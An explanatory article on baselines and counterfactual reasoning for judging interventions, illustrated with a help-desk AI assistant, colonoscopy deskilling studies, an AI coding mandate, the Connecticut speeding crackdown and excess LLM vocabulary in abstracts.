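# Baselines and repeated measurement for judging change in deployed systems and interventions

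## What a baseline is and what it takes to attribute a change

A baseline is a measurement of an outcome from before an intervention could have affected it. An intervention is anything introduced that someone wants to judge, such as a school programme, a law, a product release or an update to an AI model. A follow-up is a measurement of the same outcome after the intervention has begun. Evaluators of schools, clinics and aid projects routinely compare the two measurements, and so do software firms after a release. But they usually want to know whether the intervention changed anything, and for that they also need the counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been at follow-up without the intervention. Nobody can measure a counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it, and study designs differ largely in how they estimate it.

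Some definitions of a baseline are looser. INTRAC's *Baselines* (2023), a guide for charities that run development projects, uses the OECD's definition, which covers any analysis of the situation before an intervention that allows later comparison. A general needs assessment can count as a baseline under this definition, although INTRAC points out that staff normally carry one out before they have chosen indicators or decided whom they mean to reach. The stricter definition requires measuring the same outcome at both dates. It also requires the first measurement to be taken before the intervention could have had any effect, and effects can begin before the launch. If an office announces a new tool in April and switches it on in June, staff may already have changed their habits by May, so a baseline measured in May may include part of the effect.

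### Two outcomes, of which one is observed

Statisticians write the counterfactual down with a device called potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits its first use in the study of causation to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Take any unit u that an intervention might reach: a patient, a pupil, a village. The unit has two outcomes at follow-up. Y(u, with) is the value it would show with the intervention, and Y(u, without) is the value it would show without. The effect of the intervention on that unit is the difference:

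effect on u = Y(u, with) − Y(u, without)

In *Problem of causal inference*, van Buuren describes a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on the standard treatment and one more year after a new kind of surgery. The effect of the surgery on Joyce is minus three years. But if her doctors choose the standard treatment, they see her live four years and never learn that she would have lived one year after surgery. At least half of the information needed to calculate the effect is always missing. We cannot observe both values on the same unit, so we cannot observe the effect. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

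Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Joyce's minus three years is the effect of surgery compared with the standard treatment, and the figure would differ if the alternative were no treatment. People often leave the "without" condition vague, although those who go without an intervention are always doing something else.

Researchers usually get around this problem by estimating an average across units instead of the effect on a single unit. The units that get the intervention give information about the average of Y(u, with), and the others give information about the average of Y(u, without). According to the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation*, most research designs aim to estimate the difference between these two averages, called the average treatment effect. But an average saving of three minutes per task is compatible with half of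 the staff saving eight minutes and the other half losing two. Holland warns that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to the particular unit someone cares about.

### Splitting an observed change into four parts

In an invented example, a help desk has 20 agents, who all handle the same number of tickets. On 1 June, without notice, the company switches on an AI assistant that drafts their replies. In May the average ticket took 40 minutes, and in June it takes 32. The manager reports that the assistant saves eight minutes a ticket.

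Other things also lowered the desk's average at around the same time. Four agents who had averaged 48 minutes in May left at the end of that month. The 16 who stayed had averaged 38, so the desk's average would have dropped by two minutes even if nobody had worked any faster. The ticketing software also began stopping the clock when the customer closed the chat rather than when the agent filed the notes, which took a minute off every ticket. Finally, the agents were still learning a product that the company had released in February. They had been getting faster by two minutes a month and would have done so again in June. That leaves three minutes of the drop to attribute to the assistant.

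The observed change thus has four parts:

follow-up − baseline = effect + change that would have happened anyway + change in who is measured + instrument change

32 − 40 = (−3) + (−2) + (−2) + (−1)

The same split follows from the potential outcomes. For the 16 agents who stayed, timed on the old clock, the June average is 33 with the assistant and would have been 36 without it; their May average was 38. The effect is 33 − 36. The change that would have happened anyway is 36 − 38, the change in who is measured is 38 − 40, and the instrument change is 32 − 33. The values in between cancel, so the parts always add up to the observed change, whatever the numbers. (Had new agents joined in June, the sum would still hold, but somebody would have to guess how fast the newcomers would have been in May.)

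What counts as a change in who is measured depends on the unit of analysis. If the four agents left because of the assistant, their departure is one of its effects on the desk, though it made no individual agent faster. Weber, van der Laan and Petersen (2013) faced this kind of question in *Challenges in Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention with Pre-Post Data*, when studying a national nutrition programme in Madagascar. Each survey round had weighed different children in the same communities, and the programme served whole communities, so they used the community as their unit and its average weight-for-age as the outcome.

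The manager can recover two of the four parts from records. The staff list shows who left, and running both clocks side by side for a week would reveal the missing minute. With these removed, a fall of five minutes remains, from 38 to 33. The May and June figures cannot divide those five minutes between the assistant and everything else that was going on. The division depends entirely on the number one supplies for a June without the assistant:

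| June average without the assistant | Change that would have happened anyway | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes | −5 | 0 |
| 36 minutes | −2 | −3 |
| 38 minutes | 0 | −5 |
| 44 minutes | +6 | −11 |

All four rows fit the same two measurements. The last would be right if, say, a faulty product update had sent the desk many more hard tickets in June. The manager's figure of eight minutes would then be too low. Something similar seems to have happened in Madagascar. Weber and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Galasso and Umapathi, who found that the programme reduced the share of underweight children in the communities it served between 1997/98 and 2004, while malnutrition was getting worse in the communities it did not serve. If malnutrition would otherwise have worsened in the served communities too, comparing only their own figures before and after would have understated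 the programme's effect.

### Describing a change and attributing it

"The logged average fell from 40 minutes to 32" describes a change in the log, and the log is enough to support it. "The agents became five minutes faster" also describes a change, but supporting it requires the same people and the same clock at both dates. "The assistant made the agents three minutes faster" attributes a change to a cause. The glossary in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines attribution as ascribing a causal link between observed or expected changes and a specific intervention. More data of the same sort will not turn a description into an attribution. Holland treats inference about associations as descriptive statistics, whereas causal inference also rests on usually untestable assumptions about the outcome nobody saw.

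*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard textbook on field experiments, takes three conditions for causation from John Stuart Mill: the cause came before the effect, the two are related, and no plausible alternative explanation remains. A baseline helps a good deal with the first two. At the help desk, handling time was lower after the assistant arrived. But the help desk doesn't meet the third condition, because the February product could also plausibly explain the drop.

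Describing a change is still useful even when its cause is unknown. Whoever draws up the July rota needs to know how long tickets now take, but not why. The same eight-minute figure is not enough to decide whether to renew the assistant's licence, because that decision depends partly on whether the assistant caused the change.

### A baseline used alone is a forecast of no change

When the manager subtracts 40 from 32 and credits the assistant with the difference, he assumes, probably without noticing, that June without the assistant would have looked just like May. Every before-after comparison, meaning follow-up minus baseline in a single group, depends on the same assumption because it uses the baseline as the counterfactual.

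Sometimes the forecast is a good one. In Holland's example, anyone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on believes that the switch did it. That belief rests on two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the lamp's response does not depend on when the switch is flicked. Causal transience means that the earlier "off" condition, and the act of checking it, did not affect what came later. If the lamp were already flickering on and off by itself, temporal stability would fail and the inference would no longer be justified. INTRAC gives an example from aid work. If a project brings a new purification technique to a community and the water then gets cleaner, the project was probably the cause, because little else was likely to clean the water in the meantime.

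People and organisations are seldom so stable. According to training slides on Capacity4dev, a European Union site on development work, a baseline of young people's incomes before a vocational course is likely to be a poor estimate of the counterfactual, because the economy or the weather would have changed their incomes anyway. Measuring the same people twice does not solve this problem. Shadish and colleagues discuss infants with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which phenylalanine builds up and damages the nervous system unless a special diet begins early. Suppose doctors compared infants after three months without the diet with the same infants once they were on it. The infants would be older at the second measurement, and the first three months would have done permanent damage. The period without the diet would therefore change the outcome of the period with it, so Holland's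 second assumption fails as well as his first.

A baseline gives a numerical forecast of what would have happened without a change, and even a weak forecast is better than none. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a survey written for a handbook of research on teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) wrote that studies that measure one group once, after the event, are "of almost no scientific value", because the reader can only compare the result with a general impression of what would otherwise have happened.

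The same work contains the standard list of reasons why that number may mislead. In one line each:

- History: some other event between the two measurements moves the outcome.
- Maturation: people change with the passage of time itself, growing older, hungrier or more tired.
- Testing: going through the first measurement alters the result of the second.
- Instrumentation: the measuring device, the observers or the scorers change.
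- Regression: a group picked for its extreme scores will be less extreme when measured again.
- Selection: the groups under comparison already differed before the intervention.
- Attrition, which they call experimental mortality: people drop out, and the leavers differ from the stayers.

History, maturation, testing and regression all contribute to the change that would have happened anyway. The clock is an example of instrumentation, and the four departed agents are an example of attrition. Selection applies only when there is a second group, as does an eighth threat on the list, that the groups mature at different speeds. Campbell and Stanley illustrate history with a 1940 classroom study in which students' attitudes shifted while they were reading Nazi propaganda. France fell in the same period, and Campbell and Stanley judged that the more likely cause. For testing, they report that people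 new to intelligence tests can gain three to five IQ points on average just by taking a second one. A threat counts against a study only if it is plausible there. Campbell and Stanley accept the simple before-after comparison for much of physical science, where a laboratory can keep other influences out. They published their summary tables of designs and threats "with extreme reluctance" because they feared that readers would rely on the plus and minus signs and skip the reasoning.

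Stronger designs improve the forecast of what the June average would have been without the assistant. If the help desk also has March and April averages for the 16 remaining agents, 42 and 40 minutes, an evaluator can see the average falling by two minutes a month and extend the line to 36 for June. This is the idea behind an interrupted time series, though in practice three months are far too few to trust a trend, and the forecast is good only if the trend would have continued. The evaluator could also use a second desk that supports the same product without the assistant. If that desk's average fell from 45 minutes to 43, taking the same two minutes off the first desk's 38 also gives 36. This method is called difference-in-differences, and it relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both desks would have changed equally without the assistant. Alternatively, the company could have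 given the assistant to eight of the 16 agents at random and used the June average of the other eight as its forecast. Random assignment removes the need for any assumption about trends, but with eight agents in each group, chance could easily shift the answer by a minute or two.

The forecasts agree here because the example is invented. With real data they can differ, and the data alone may not show which to believe. Weber and colleagues derive three different quantities from the Madagascar surveys. Each equals the programme's true average effect under its own set of assumptions. One compares communities after the programme while holding their baseline level fixed, and any unmeasured difference between them can still bias it. The other two are versions of difference-in-differences, which can remove certain unmeasured differences but introduce a bias of their own when their extra assumptions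 fail.

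## One group followed over time

Evaluators often have only one group and no way to assign anything at random, so they must estimate the counterfactual from that group's own past. With a single baseline measurement, they can only forecast no change. That forecast is least accurate when someone chose the group because its baseline was extreme.

### How far an extreme value falls back

Suppose a city scores its road junctions for danger every year, and the average score is 50. The city puts cameras at the junctions that scored 70. A year later those junctions average 59, and the mayor credits the cameras with the 11-point drop.

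Part of a junction's score is lasting, such as its layout and the traffic through it. The rest is passing: a wet winter, a few drunk drivers, bad luck. Write L for the distance of the lasting part from the city average, and e₁ and e₂ for the passing parts in the two years. Without cameras,

baseline deviation = L + e₁

follow-up deviation = L + e₂

Assume that the passing parts average zero across the city, vary equally in both years, and are unrelated to L and to each other. The correlation r between the two years' scores is then the lasting share of the variance:

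r = var(L) / (var(L) + var(e))

Junctions that score 70 tend to have a high L, but they also tend to have had a bad year. The best straight-line prediction of L from the baseline deviation has a slope equal to the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of the baseline deviation. The covariance is just var(L), because e₁ is unrelated to L, so the slope is r again. The baseline carries no information about e₂, and the best guess for e₂ is zero. Hence

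expected follow-up deviation = r × baseline deviation

If r is 0.6, junctions that stood 20 points above the average should stand 12 points above it a year later, falling from 70 to 62 even without cameras. Regression to the mean therefore accounts for 8 of the mayor's 11 points, which leaves 3 for the cameras and everything else that happened that year. If r were 0.9, the expected fall would be 2 points, and if r were 0.3, it would be 14.

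The junctions' long-term safety has not improved. Those that scored 30 should rise to 38, other junctions will have their own good and bad years, and the city's scores will stay as spread out as before.

The city can reduce the problem by choosing junctions on a longer record. Averaging four years of scores cuts the variance of the passing part to a quarter, which raises the slope from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4/4), or about 0.86. Junctions that averaged 20 points above the city average over four years would then fall by about 3 points instead of 8. The city can also choose junctions on one year's scores and take the baseline from the following year, before the cameras go up. The chosen junctions should already have fallen to 62 by then, and without cameras they should stay there. But this leaves the most dangerous junctions without cameras for that year.

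Choosing when to introduce a change can bias the results in the same way as choosing where to introduce it. A firm that buys a new tool right after its worst quarter will probably see an improvement whether or not the tool works.

### Unassisted colonoscopies after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who get used to AI help become worse at working without it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. After that, the software was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies without AI from the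 three months before the introduction with colonoscopies on AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The figures for the single centres, worked out from the counts in the article, differ a good deal:

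| Centre | Before | After | Change in points, from unrounded rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres with the highest baselines, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could be the reason. The gap between the highest and lowest centres shrank from 18 points to under 9, as one would expect if chance had exaggerated the differences in autumn. The doctors' rates also converged, with the five women falling from 37.5% to 22.4% and the fourteen men from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression is a weaker explanation for the fall in the whole group, however, because nothing suggests that anyone picked these centres for a high detection rate that autumn, and the confidence interval already allows for chance variation in the overall baseline.

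Other explanations are harder to dismiss. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year. The centres used the freed capacity to see more diagnostic patients from the waiting list, so procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits in that time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds season as a possible explanation, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

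The patients changed too. After the introduction, the median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. Having fewer older patients should lower the detection rate, while having more men should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. But the records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so no adjustment could fully account for a change in why people came.

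Detection was 25.3% on days when the software was on, above the 22.4% on AI-off days but below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison arm have become worse than they used to be. The same figures would also fit if the patients who came off the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find, which lowered detection on all days, and the software raised it by about three points when it was on. More months of baseline would help account for seasonal effects and regression to the mean. They would help much less with the screening programme, because its suspension came within about five weeks of the software's arrival at every centre.

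The journal printed several letters in reply. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but questioned the word "deskilling". They argued that doctors who can rely on a tool to spot polyps may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, and that hospitals should track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials still had to determine whether the effect was real.

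The closest thing to a replication came from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, which had an odds ratio of 0.69, but not a smaller fall. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, the difference between their first and third phases was close to zero.

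This does not quite contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after AI had been removed, while Budzyń and colleagues measured them on days without AI in weeks when they were also using it. Both results could be right if reliance on the software is a habit that fades soon after the software is removed, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Their study also followed one group over time, but for longer. The less experienced doctors reached the third phase an average of about two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, so improvement from practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors in that study who already detected many adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the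 others showed no significant change.

### A doubled count of pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

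Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in the baseline period, January to April 2025. In April 2026 they wrote 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. On the company's measure, which counts merged requests and includes engineers with none, the increase was 2.31 times. Both increases are before-after comparisons, so the four parts of an observed change apply to them.

Turnover does not explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active throughout raised their output by 2.3 times. A more serious worry when the count is also a target is that developers can double it by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. But He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make gaming unlikely, but He and colleagues note that the checks do not measure the value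 of the added code.

To estimate how much would have changed anyway, He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, a form of difference-in-differences. Their main estimate is 1.46 times, at the level of AI use that developers had reached by April 2026. In their model, the remaining factor of about 1.4 (2.09 divided by 1.46) comes from whatever affected all the developers in a given month. That might include pressure from the target or changes in how the company worked. It might also include better AI models, so AI could still account for some of the factor.

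The size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. A simpler model that treats adoption as a single step gives a gain of about 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted give roughly 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to the tools. They are confident that the effect is positive but much less sure of its size. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools.

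Some developers were already using an AI code editor in early 2025, so January to April is a baseline for the mandate but only a partial one for AI use. He et al. avoid this problem in their main analysis by measuring from the date of each developer's first recorded use.

No other company has supplied a comparable record of such a mandate. According to He and colleagues, the nearest large comparison in the literature covered 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who made about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Having more work may also have led the engineers to use AI more, so this figure has a similar weakness.

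Outside evidence on code review offers a slightly closer comparison. At the company, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and uses the first quarter of 2024 as a baseline, when its detection methods found no AI-written pull requests. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI throughout the period. The rate for AI-written requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. The steepness of the company's decline in human review may therefore be partly due to the company itself, so it does not show what AI coding usually does.

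### Fitting a line before and after

Evaluators usually analyse an interrupted time series with segmented regression, which needs many measurements on both sides of a known date. The outcome at time t is

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D(t) + b₃(t − T)D(t) + error

where T is the date of the intervention and D(t) is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The four coefficients are:

- b₀, the level at the start of the series
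- b₁, the slope before the intervention
- b₂, the change in level at the intervention
- b₃, the change in slope after it

The counterfactual is the pre-intervention trend line extended forward, b₀ + b₁t. The estimated effect at any later time t is the difference between the fitted post-intervention line and this extended line, b₂ + b₃(t − T).

For example, the help desk's 16 remaining agents averaged 42, 40 and 38 minutes in March, April and May. With March as t = 0, b₀ is 42 and b₁ is −2, and extending this line gives 36, 34 and 32 minutes for June, July and August. Suppose the agents, timed on the old clock, actually average 33, 30 and 27 minutes in those months. These averages are 3, 4 and 5 minutes below the line, so the assistant's arrival coincided with an immediate drop of three minutes (b₂ = −3) and a monthly decline that was one minute steeper (b₃ = −1).

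Comparing May with August would give a change of −11 minutes and attribute all of it to the assistant, although the old trend already predicted six minutes of the drop. The two coefficients can also have opposite signs. If a new tool slows people down at first and they then learn to use it, b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative, and a single follow-up in the first month would make the tool look harmful.

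A long enough series deals with some of the threats to a before-after comparison. Steady improvement from practice appears as a slope before the intervention, and an unusually good or bad baseline month stands out against the months around it. The series also shows roughly how much the outcome normally varies from one point to the next, which two measurements cannot show. Shadish and colleagues count the design among the strongest available without random assignment, especially when the evaluator adds a feature such as a second series from a place without the intervention. In one of their examples, the trend in traffic deaths changed in Arizona and San Diego when new driving laws came in, while El Paso, which had no such new laws, showed no comparable shift.

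This approach depends on the old trend being a good predictor of what would have happened without the intervention. If a learning curve is about to flatten, a straight line fitted to it will forecast too much improvement and make the intervention look worse than it was. The evaluator should specify the date and shape of the expected effect before looking at the data, because almost any noisy series has some month where the trend appears to change.

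One check is to pretend that the intervention happened on another date. He and colleagues did this when studying whether particular model releases had raised output. They tested three real release dates and a fake one, August 2025, when no model came out. The estimated jump at the fake date was as large as those at the real ones. AI use was rising steeply throughout the period, so a jump estimated at nearly any date would have included some of that growth. He and colleagues concluded that they could not determine the effect of any single release from their data.

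### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died in motor accidents in Connecticut, the highest figure of the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose his licence for thirty days, for sixty days after a second conviction, and indefinitely after a third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges, and he threatened not to reappoint the lenient ones. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, compared with 231 in the same months of 1955. Over the whole of 1956, 284 people died. Ribicoff claimed that the programme had saved forty lives, a reduction of 12.3%, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

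Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, placed the two totals in a series running from 1951 to 1959. In that series, the drop of forty deaths looked much less remarkable because it was well within the range of Connecticut's year-to-year changes. Deaths had risen by more than twice as much between 1954 and 1955, and by more in 1953 as well. The fall of 1956 was the largest in the nine years, but only by a trivial margin over the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958.

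The series also shows why regression to the mean is so plausible here. 1955 was the highest point, and the governor acted because it was so high. Campbell and Ross contrast this with an earthquake, which does not strike a town because the town has had a bad year. After a peak like 1955, one would expect fewer deaths in 1956 with or without a crackdown. (They write that r stands for the percentage of regression. Strictly, r is the share of the deviation that should remain, and 1 − r is the share that should disappear.)

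The data from later years support the governor's case better than his own figures do. Deaths did not rise in any year from 1956 to 1959, whereas before the crackdown they had gone up and down. In segmented regression terms, the change in level is unimpressive, and any evidence of an effect is in the change in slope.

Campbell and Ross then looked at four neighbouring states. Deaths per head fell in all of them in 1956, and Rhode Island's fall was larger than Connecticut's. This is strong evidence against the claim that the crackdown saved forty lives. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states taken together widened. Regression to the mean can explain one good year after a terrible one, but it does not easily explain why the gap kept widening for three more years.

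Statistical tests were inconclusive. The simplest tests for a change in slope or level assume that each year's error is independent of the last. In most real series, neighbouring points share some error, and Campbell and Ross warn that such tests then find too many significant changes. Glass's companion paper, *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (1968), used a method that allows for this dependence. Campbell and Ross report that, in his analysis, the fall in Connecticut's monthly deaths did not quite reach the 10% level of significance. Measured against the four other states separately, the effect was between the 5% and 7% levels on a one-sided test. Campbell and Ross found "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused the decline, and they added that regression can also produce statistically significant results.

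A long series can also mislead if the record-keeping changes along with the policy. Campbell and Ross found no sign of this in Connecticut, but they give two cases from elsewhere. Recorded suicides in Prussia jumped by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the civil service took over the records from the local police. Recorded crime in Chicago rose sharply after a reform of the police, presumably because officers had begun to report it more fully. Reformers often change the record-keeping in the same year as the service, which puts a break in the series just when the reform's effect would begin to show.

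Another of their series showed a far clearer change. Before the crackdown, almost none of the state's licence suspensions were for driving while already suspended. Afterwards, about 4 to 6% were. Nine yearly points were enough this time because the earlier values stayed close to zero, and the length of a series matters less than how well its past predicts its future. Drivers who needed their cars had evidently kept driving, although Campbell and Ross allow that the police may also have been looking harder for them.

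### Counting words in old abstracts

Scientific abstracts provide a useful baseline because researchers publish a huge number every year, and the share containing any ordinary word tends to drift slowly. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak and colleagues relied on this stability to estimate how widely researchers were using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in biomedical writing. They used abstracts written before LLMs came into use to forecast how often each word would have appeared without them, then measured how far its actual frequency exceeded the forecast. The approach resembles estimates of excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic, which Kobak had earlier worked on with Ariel Karlinsky.

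For example, suppose a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2020, 2.1% in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022. If that trend had continued, it would have appeared in 2.4% in 2024. If it actually appeared in 6.4%, the excess is 4 percentage points. If chatbots are the only reason for the excess, authors used them on at least 4% of that year's abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because a chatbot can rewrite an abstract without using this word.

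The excess does not show which abstracts contain machine-written prose, because some authors always liked the word and 2.4% of abstracts would have contained it anyway. The method estimates a share of the whole literature and cannot show whether any single author used a machine, so it does not need a detector that can tell human prose from machine prose.

Archived text made a clean baseline. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so it cannot have influenced abstracts published in 2019. Those abstracts have not changed since, and a researcher can count their words with the same program used for abstracts from 2024. This avoids the kind of instrument change that spoiled the Prussian figures. Researchers writing in 2019 also did not know that anyone would compare their vocabulary with a later year's, so the measurement could not have influenced them. Most outcomes leave no such record, and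 a research team that wants to know how people felt or worked in 2019 cannot now measure it in the same way.

The archive also includes many years before chatbots could have affected the writing. Kobak and colleagues looked for excess words in every year from 2013 onwards, and the early years serve the same purpose as the fake release date in the coding study. They did find some excess words in those years. In 2016, "mitogenome" rose well above its forecast, mostly because of a single journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*. This could happen without anyone changing how they wrote, because that journal's papers made up more of the word's use, which is a change in who is measured.

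A later study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), extends the idea from abstracts to whole articles. It applies a new method, also based on changing word frequencies, to open-access papers in the PubMed Central archive. It estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of papers showed an excess of vocabulary associated with language models, which is higher than earlier estimates. The figure includes papers with some sign of such help, so a paper in which a chatbot polished one paragraph may count the same as one that it largely wrote. A forecast for 2025 is also further from the last years without chatbots than a forecast for 2023, so ordinary changes in the language are more likely to be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

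Older text cannot show that chatbots were the only new influence on vocabulary after 2022. In 2020 the pandemic brought many words into medical abstracts that earlier trends would not have predicted, and a careless analyst could have attributed them to anything else that began that year. The type of word helps narrow down the cause. A new disease introduces new nouns, but it would not lead surgeons and plant biologists to start using the same verbs and adjectives in the same months, whereas chatbots could. A rise across unrelated fields is also hard to explain by a new journal or research topic. Still, publishers may have changed their editing services at about the same time, or the mix of authors may have shifted. Some researchers have probably picked up the fashionable words from reading chatbot-assisted papers, and their abstracts would add to the excess even if they wrote every sentence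 themselves.

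## Comparison groups with baselines of their own

Rhode Island's road deaths were evidence against the Connecticut governor's claim about the crackdown because they gave some idea of what 1956 would have been like in Connecticut without it. Difference-in-differences uses this kind of comparison to estimate an effect, and it needs a baseline from both groups.

Suppose the company in the help-desk example runs several other desks that have no assistant, and their logged average fell from 42 minutes in May to 37 in June.

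| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk with the assistant | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Desks without it | 42 | 37 | −5 |
| Difference | −2 | −5 | −3 |

The assistant saves an estimated three minutes a ticket, not the manager's eight. Comparing the desks in June alone would give five minutes, because the assistant's desk was already two minutes faster in May.

The evaluator can get this answer without knowing about the new clock or the February product. If every desk switched to the new clock and all the agents were still learning the product, both rows include the effects of those changes, and the subtraction removes them. But the departure of four slow agents took two minutes off the first desk's average, and the subtraction removes those minutes only if turnover, or something else, took about as much off the average at the other desks.

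### What the subtraction assumes

Let T be the average of the group that gets the intervention and C the average of the comparison group, with 0 for baseline and 1 for follow-up. The estimate is

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Now write T₁* for the first group's counterfactual average at follow-up. Adding and subtracting T₁* gives

estimate = (T₁ − T₁*) + [(T₁* − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)]

The first term is the effect of the intervention on the group that received it. The term in square brackets is the change that group would have had without the intervention, minus the change in the comparison group. Under parallel trends this term is zero, so the first desk's average would also have fallen by five minutes, to 35. The two groups can start at different levels because a constant gap between them cancels out.

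The assumption depends on the unit of measurement. The other desks' average fell by five minutes, or about 12%. If the first desk would have improved by the same percentage without the assistant, its June average would have been 35.2 minutes and the saving would be 3.2 minutes. When two groups start at different levels and the comparison group changes, their trends cannot be parallel in both minutes and percentages. The difference between the two estimates is trivial here, but it can be large when one group starts at twice the level of the other.

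The intervention must also have no effect on the comparison group. If the company began sending hard tickets from the first desk to the others in June, the other desks would slow down, and the assistant would appear to save more time than it did.

An estimated effect can depend heavily on the comparison group. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states that February and November. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect is therefore a gain of 2.75 jobs per restaurant, of which 0.59 comes from the rise in New Jersey and 2.16 from the fall in Pennsylvania. This estimate is right only if employment in New Jersey would have fallen by the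 same amount without the increase. With one baseline per state, the data cannot be used to check whether employment in the two states had been moving together before the increase.

### Why several baselines help, and what they cannot prove

Suppose the first desk averaged 44 minutes in March, 42 in April and 40 in May. If the other desks averaged 46, 44 and 42, the two groups were improving at the same pace, and we could reasonably expect the same in June. If the other desks had stayed at 42 minutes throughout, parallel trends would look much less plausible.

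Researchers usually make this check with an event study. They calculate the gap between the groups in every period and subtract the gap in a reference period, often the last one before the intervention. If the groups were moving in parallel, the results for the earlier periods should be close to zero. A steady slope before the intervention, called a pre-trend, suggests that the groups would have continued to drift apart even without the intervention.

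The parallel-trends assumption concerns what would have happened after the intervention began, so a flat line before then does not prove it. A faulty product update could reach one desk on 1 June and spoil the comparison after years of parallel figures. The check can also miss a drift that was already under way. If the monthly gap is accurate only to within two minutes, a drift of one minute a month, which would account for a third of the estimated saving, could easily go unnoticed in three months of data.

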